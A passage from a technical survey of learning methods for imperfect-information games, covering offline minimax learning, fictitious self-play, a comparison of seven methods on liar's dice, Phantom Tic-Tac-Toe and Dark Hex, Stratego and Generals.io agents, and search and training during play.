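In the games Cui and Du studied, players can see the state. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-sum games in which each player acts only once and has private information, such as how much it values an item at auction. The recordings show both players' private information, but the resulting policy can use only its own player's.

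Hidden information changes which recordings the learner needs, because it changes the equilibrium. For any K of at least 3, Liu, Chen and colleagues constructed a game with K private types per player and a dataset for which C* is 4K when the types are hidden and 4K² when everyone can see them. With ten types, C* is 40 instead of 400, so the data cover the equilibrium ten times better when the types are hidden. With other datasets, hiding the types can make coverage worse.

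Their algorithm estimates how likely each combination of types is, estimates the payoffs pessimistically and solves the resulting game. Its error shrinks as 1/√n with n recordings, the same rate as without hidden information, but the guarantee has large constants. With ten types and two actions per player, C* = 40, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 25 billion recordings. Liu and colleagues leave open the case of games with several steps, in which a player's actions can reveal its private information.

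Practical methods try to simulate new opponents using old data. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) weights recorded games to imitate play against a different opponent, then uses ordinary offline learning to find a best response. It repeats this against the average of the policies found so far. In Leduc poker, the method came close to equilibrium when the recordings covered every information set and action, and it still reduced exploitability when they did not. Like replay, the method depends on importance weights, which become more uneven as games get longer.

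Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided these weights by learning a model of the game. They used a bargaining game in which two players divide a set of items, and each player knows only its own values for them. The players take turns making offers and get nothing if they don't agree within ten turns.

COffeE-PSRO trains several networks on the recordings and treats disagreement between their reward predictions as a sign of missing data. It then uses the learned model to run policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which build up a collection of policies. New policies lose reward for entering situations where the networks disagree. In some training episodes, the opponent acts at random and the new policy learns only to avoid these situations. This favours policies for which the data also cover the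 opponent's possible deviations.

The table shows how much a player could gain by deviating from the result in the real game, averaged over ten trials. All three methods use the same cautious rule to choose the final mixture of policies.

| Recordings | COffeE-PSRO | Learned model without penalties | The same, mixed with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 games, random play | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
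| 1,000 games, random play | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 games, random play | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 500 games, equilibrium play | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 games, equilibrium play | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 games, equilibrium play | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

COffeE-PSRO usually did best, but with only 500 random games, simple imitation did slightly better. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that such a small dataset has too little information to show where caution is needed.

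Imitation did worst when the recordings came from equilibrium play. These recordings mixed five equilibria, and outside zero-sum games such a mixture may not be an equilibrium. Suppose two players divide ten items. In one equilibrium, player 1 takes seven and player 2 takes three, and in another the shares are reversed. If each player copies one of these equilibria at random, then in a quarter of games both demand seven items and fail to agree.

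Too much caution also made the results worse. When Nguyen and Wellman raised the penalty for disagreement from 4 to 6 in the version used for their main results, the possible gain from deviating rose from 2.12 to 3.75. Stronger penalties made the model's payoff estimates more accurate for the policies it produced, but kept it from producing better ones. They chose the penalty by testing policies in the real game, which someone with only recordings could not do.

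## Which methods learn most from a given amount of play?

The strongest game-playing agents still learn mainly from fresh self-play, even when replay, learned models and recordings are available. With the largest comparison of exploitability so far, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* challenges the assumption that methods grounded in game theory clearly beat general-purpose policy gradients such as PPO in this kind of training when information is hidden. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes this long-held assumption.

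### Fictitious play and its neural version

In ordinary self-play, some single-agent methods always choose the action with the highest estimated value, so they cannot bluff at the right rate. Policy gradient methods can randomise, but their policies tend to cycle through strategies without settling. Researchers therefore adapted three older procedures to neural networks. Earlier sections cover two of them, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and the double-oracle method behind PSRO. The third, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones.

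Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with rock, then repeatedly choose the best response to the opponent's average play so far, switching actions whenever two are equally good. They play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and then paper again. After these ten choices, their average play is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, and a best response to it wins 0.1 per round. In this game, this gain is 1/t after t choices, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 choices. Finding a best response takes only simple arithmetic here, but in a large game each one is a complete reinforcement-learning problem.

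Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), introduced by Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, avoids training each response from scratch. Perolat and colleagues summarise how it works:

1. Each player has one network for its best response and another for its average policy.
2. The best-response network trains by reinforcement learning against the opponent's average policy, reusing stored experience.
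3. The average network learns to imitate the best responses the player has used so far.
4. Both networks keep training together, and the average policy is the final result.

In Leduc poker, NFSP approached a Nash equilibrium while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. In limit Texas hold'em, it played nearly as well as the strongest programs of the time, which relied heavily on expert knowledge. These results supported the view that hidden information requires special methods.

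### Seven methods on five games

Later comparisons were hard to interpret. Researchers usually measured exploitability in very small games, such as Leduc poker with its 936 infosets. In larger games they had programs play each other, which may not give a clear ranking because A can beat B and B beat C while C beats A. Software written for the new comparison calculates exact exploitability in games with 6 to 27 million infosets in under two minutes.

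They used liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3 × 3 Dark Hex. In the classical versions, a player who tries an occupied cell chooses another. In the "abrupt" versions, the player loses the turn. (The figure of 23.3 million infosets used earlier for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe belongs to the abrupt version.)

The comparison covered seven methods. NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle and ESCHER represented CFR. Three were generic policy gradients: PPO, a variant called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent, which the team implemented as PPO with one extra penalty. The seventh was Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), a less standard policy gradient.

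For each method and game, the team tried 50 random combinations of settings, running each combination three times for ten million steps. They then gave the best five combinations ten new runs each, so that a lucky tuning run could not count as a result. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs took more than 345,000 CPU hours in total.

The three generic policy gradients did best and were about equally good. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in three games, and in classical Dark Hex it found an equilibrium in some runs but not others. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

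The team also ran exact versions of the older procedures, without neural networks or sampling. The table shows exploitability after 512 iterations. Discounted CFR gives less weight to early regrets.

| Game | Infosets | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
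| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Classical Dark Hex is easy because the first player can always win without randomising. In the other three games, fictitious play is still far from equilibrium after 512 perfect best responses, so a neural version that only approximates each response starts at a disadvantage. Exact CFR, by contrast, works very well, so ESCHER's poor results must come from converting it to sampled play and neural networks. The team suspects ESCHER's fixed, uniform exploration, which makes it hard to reach the situations that matter.

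All the learning methods are less precise than the exact solvers. In a separate check on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 after ten million steps. Discounted CFR is the better tool for a game of this size with known rules, but learning from samples becomes necessary when a solver can't go through the whole game.

The entropy coefficient helps explain why PPO had looked so weak before. It sets how strongly training rewards a policy for playing closer to uniformly at random. The generic methods did best with values between 0.05 and 0.2, but the PPO defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who used PPO as a baseline without changing the default would probably have seen it fail.

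### Where the ranking could change

Every method received the same tuning effort, but the starting values may have favored the generic methods. Most settings started from the defaults in each method's published code, and the random search varied them by powers of two. For the entropy coefficient, however, the generic methods started from a value that had already worked in games with hidden information. The search could also have missed a good setting for PSRO or ESCHER far from the defaults. The team had predicted the outcome, and reported every run partly so that others could check for bias.

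The comparison used the original forms of NFSP and PSRO. Dozens of later variants exist, and at least one, Global PSRO, needed far fewer steps than standard PSRO in Goofspiel.

Every run stopped at ten million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods were still improving then. The ranking could differ after one million steps or one billion.

Four of the five games are played on nine-cell boards, where even random players soon finish a game and learn who won. None of the five requires a long, exact sequence of actions before any useful reward. Lanier and colleagues' experiments with 20-step walks did require one, and in those experiments ordinary PPO self-play learned nothing useful without recorded games.

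The comparison also does not isolate the effect of averaging. It evaluated the final policies of the policy gradient methods, but for NFSP it evaluated a network trained to imitate an average policy. NFSP's results therefore reflect the slowness of fictitious play and imitation errors, as well as any benefit from averaging.

### Two larger games

Two later systems applied regularised policy gradients to much larger games. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the type of an opposing piece only when pieces fight. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a Stratego program called Ataraxos. Its training starts with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then gradually reduces both.

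Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Players see only their own cells and adjacent ones. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a single network with PPO against its current self, using only wins and losses as rewards.

The table compares the training of both systems with that of DeepNash, the earlier Stratego program.

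| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 5.5 billion | 163 million | About 55 million |
| Positions used for updates | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion | About 20 billion |
| Processors | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 H100 GPUs | 4 H200 GPUs |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week | 1 week |

Some of these figures are calculated or secondhand. DeepNash made 7.21 million updates with 768 games each, for a total of 5.5 billion games. Its training time and number of positions come from Sokota and colleagues, who got the training time from a DeepNash developer's recollection. The Generals.io agent trained for 38,000 rounds of about 1.05 million turns each, or 40 billion turns in total. At an average of 730 turns per game, that is about 55 million games. Each turn produces one position per player, and training kept a quarter of these positions. Ataraxos needed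 another four GPUs for four days to train a network used only for search.

In Stratego, Ataraxos used about one thirty-fourth as many games as DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues estimate its computing cost at under $8,000, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, both at 2025 prices.

Ataraxos also appears to be much stronger. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws, and won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, but Sokota and colleagues say that most top players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works. They also differ in network design, training schedule and use of search, so nobody can attribute the whole gain in efficiency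 to the learning algorithm.

The Generals.io agent ranked first in ten consecutive weekly tables and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games over two months. Against the two highest-rated human players, its records were 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these players had 256 games to find a weakness in a fixed policy but won only 26% of them. This is better evidence of robustness than a series of games against first-time opponents, although it doesn't measure exploitability.

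### What plain self-play still needed

In Generals.io, the generals normally start at least 17 steps apart, so an untrained agent that moves at random almost never captures one. To make exploration easier, Straka and colleagues started training with the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of its games against a random player. This solves the same problem as starting from recorded positions, without needing recordings.

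Hand-designed rewards would also have helped if less play had been available. In a smaller experiment, some agents received extra reward for having more land and a larger army than the opponent. They led the agents without this reward by about 150 Elo points after a day of training (about 1.3 billion turns) and by about 90 after two days. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman level in the video game Dota 2 with PPO, relied on hand-designed rewards and a pool of past opponents.

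Averaging did help in a form that takes very little computation. The deployed Generals.io agent used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds. From round 4,000 onwards, this average beat the latest network at every checkpoint tested, by 65 Elo points on average, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. By round 39,000 the lead had fallen to 32 points. The method probably works because networks from nearby rounds of one run are similar enough to average. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks can produce nonsense, as in the earlier example of the betting network. In Ataraxos, the same method gave equal or better results and reduced the differences between runs.

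### Fast simulators

Straka and colleagues' simulator produces up to 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU when moves are random, counting all the games it runs in parallel. An earlier simulator for the same game reached 8,800 turns per second on a 64-thread machine. At the new simulator's top speed, all 40 billion training turns would take about 16 minutes, but real training ran at under 70,000 turns per second on four GPUs because running and updating the neural network took almost all the time.

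The agent did not become sample-efficient. Its 40 billion turns would take about 630 years at the game's normal speed of two turns per second. Its 55 million games are more than 300 times the number of ranked one-on-one games played on the site in two months.

When samples are this easy to generate, saving computation matters more than saving samples. Both new systems train only on positions where the chosen action turned out much better or much worse than expected. In Generals.io, agents with this filter learned about as much per turn as agents without it, but they completed up to twice as many rounds in 24 hours and ended 150 to 250 Elo points ahead. In Stratego, the filter made each round about 2.5 times faster. It also improved learning per step, which Sokota and colleagues cannot yet explain.

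A fast simulator is useful only if it is accurate. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games, nearly 3.9 million turns, and their simulator matched the official game on every cell of every turn. This kind of check is possible for a board game with fixed rules, but not for a simulation of how a robot's wheels will slip or how a human partner will react.

Budgets like these are impractical without a fast simulator. A robot that makes 20 decisions per second would need 63 years to make 40 billion. Even the earlier Generals.io simulator would have taken 52 days just to produce the turns, and commercial games that run only through a slow emulator have the same problem. The robot could complete ten million steps, the budget in the seven-method comparison, in about six days. Results at that smaller scale are more relevant to learning on real machines or with people than the records in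 Stratego and Generals.io.

Development also takes more compute than the final run. The Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours to train, while the experiments reported alongside it took almost 2,900. That is a modest amount for work on a simulator, but a robotics team would need more time on the robot for every unsuccessful setting it tried.

### Searching before each move

An agent can also use computation during play to look ahead before it moves. In chess, a search can start from the position on the board. With hidden information, the search also needs the probability of each hidden situation, which depends on the players' policies. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium policy that bets every King and a third of its Jacks. After a pass, an observer who sees neither card should assign a 40% probability to player 1 having a Jack and 60% to a Queen. If player 1 instead always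 passes, all three cards are equally likely.

Poker programs such as ReBeL search from a position defined by these probabilities and everything both players have seen. The computation required grows with the number of possible hidden situations. A player in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 possible hands, but a player in Stratego can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways. For this reason, DeepNash did not use search.

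Ataraxos avoids listing the possibilities:

1. A belief network, trained on self-play games, generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the trained policy plays both sides from these arrangements for a limited number of moves, and the program estimates who is winning.
3. The program averages the estimates for each move and makes one magnetic mirror descent update, which applies only to the current decision.
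4. It draws its move from the updated policy.

The table shows how much this adds to GPU time per move and to Elo rating. Depth is the number of moves the program plays out.

| Search | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 simulations, depth 10 | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 simulations, depth 40 | 1.26 | 2218 |
| The same, with beliefs that assume random play | 1.07 | 2148 |
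| The same, without the pull towards the trained policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

Full search gains 123 points, enough to win about two thirds of games against the same policy without search, but takes about 300 times as much computation per move. Without the pull towards the trained policy (last row), the program adapts too closely to its own network's play and becomes far weaker than with no search.

Results against people also suggest that search helps. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per player, the policy alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 in a 50-game series. With search, it won a second series by 31 to 14, although Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) also used search in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for dark chess.

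### Learning during play

Ataraxos makes only one update per decision. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, continue training for longer from the current situation. The agent may then trust its beliefs about the opponent too much.

They illustrate this with a version of matching pennies. Player 1 earns 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time. If player 1 is certain that the opponent does so, heads and tails each earn 2/3 on average, and further training may settle on always playing heads. An opponent who notices can then always play tails, leaving player 1 with nothing.

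A standard safeguard gives the opponent an imaginary choice between entering the situation and leaving with the payoff it would have had against the original policy. If the new policy is worse for player 1 in some hidden situation, the opponent enters there, and training accounts for the loss. An equilibrium of this extended game is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the original policy.

The safeguard can also block improvements. Suppose the original policy in matching pennies chooses heads half the time. Choosing heads more often would earn more against an opponent who has chosen heads, but that opponent would leave. It would earn less against an opponent who has chosen tails, and that opponent would enter. Training therefore keeps the policy at one half, although choosing heads two thirds of the time would be better.

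Kubicek and colleagues also studied a simpler protection, a pull of strength η towards the original policy. If that policy has exploitability ε and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, they proved that solving the whole game with this pull gives an exploitability of at most

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}$$

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the bound is 0.46, which guarantees little unless the original policy is already excellent. The bound also does not cover the whole game when the agent retrains only in some situations. In rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, the pull kept policies near equilibrium in practice, whereas a pull towards a moving reference let them drift into exploitable play.

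In three small games, including Leduc poker, training during play clearly improved weak policies. With the safeguard, it made the strongest policies in Leduc and Goofspiel slightly worse, probably because the estimates were noisy and the training stopped too early. In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues gave the opponent the same extra computing time to continue its ordinary training. Agents that trained during play won more than 80% of their games in Battleship, while Ataraxos's one-update method produced only a small improvement. All these agents started from R-NaD policies, so the result may not apply to a policy as strong as Ataraxos's.

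The agents could not keep what they learned this way. Changing the network's shared weights for one situation made play worse in others, so Kubicek and colleagues restored the original network after every game.
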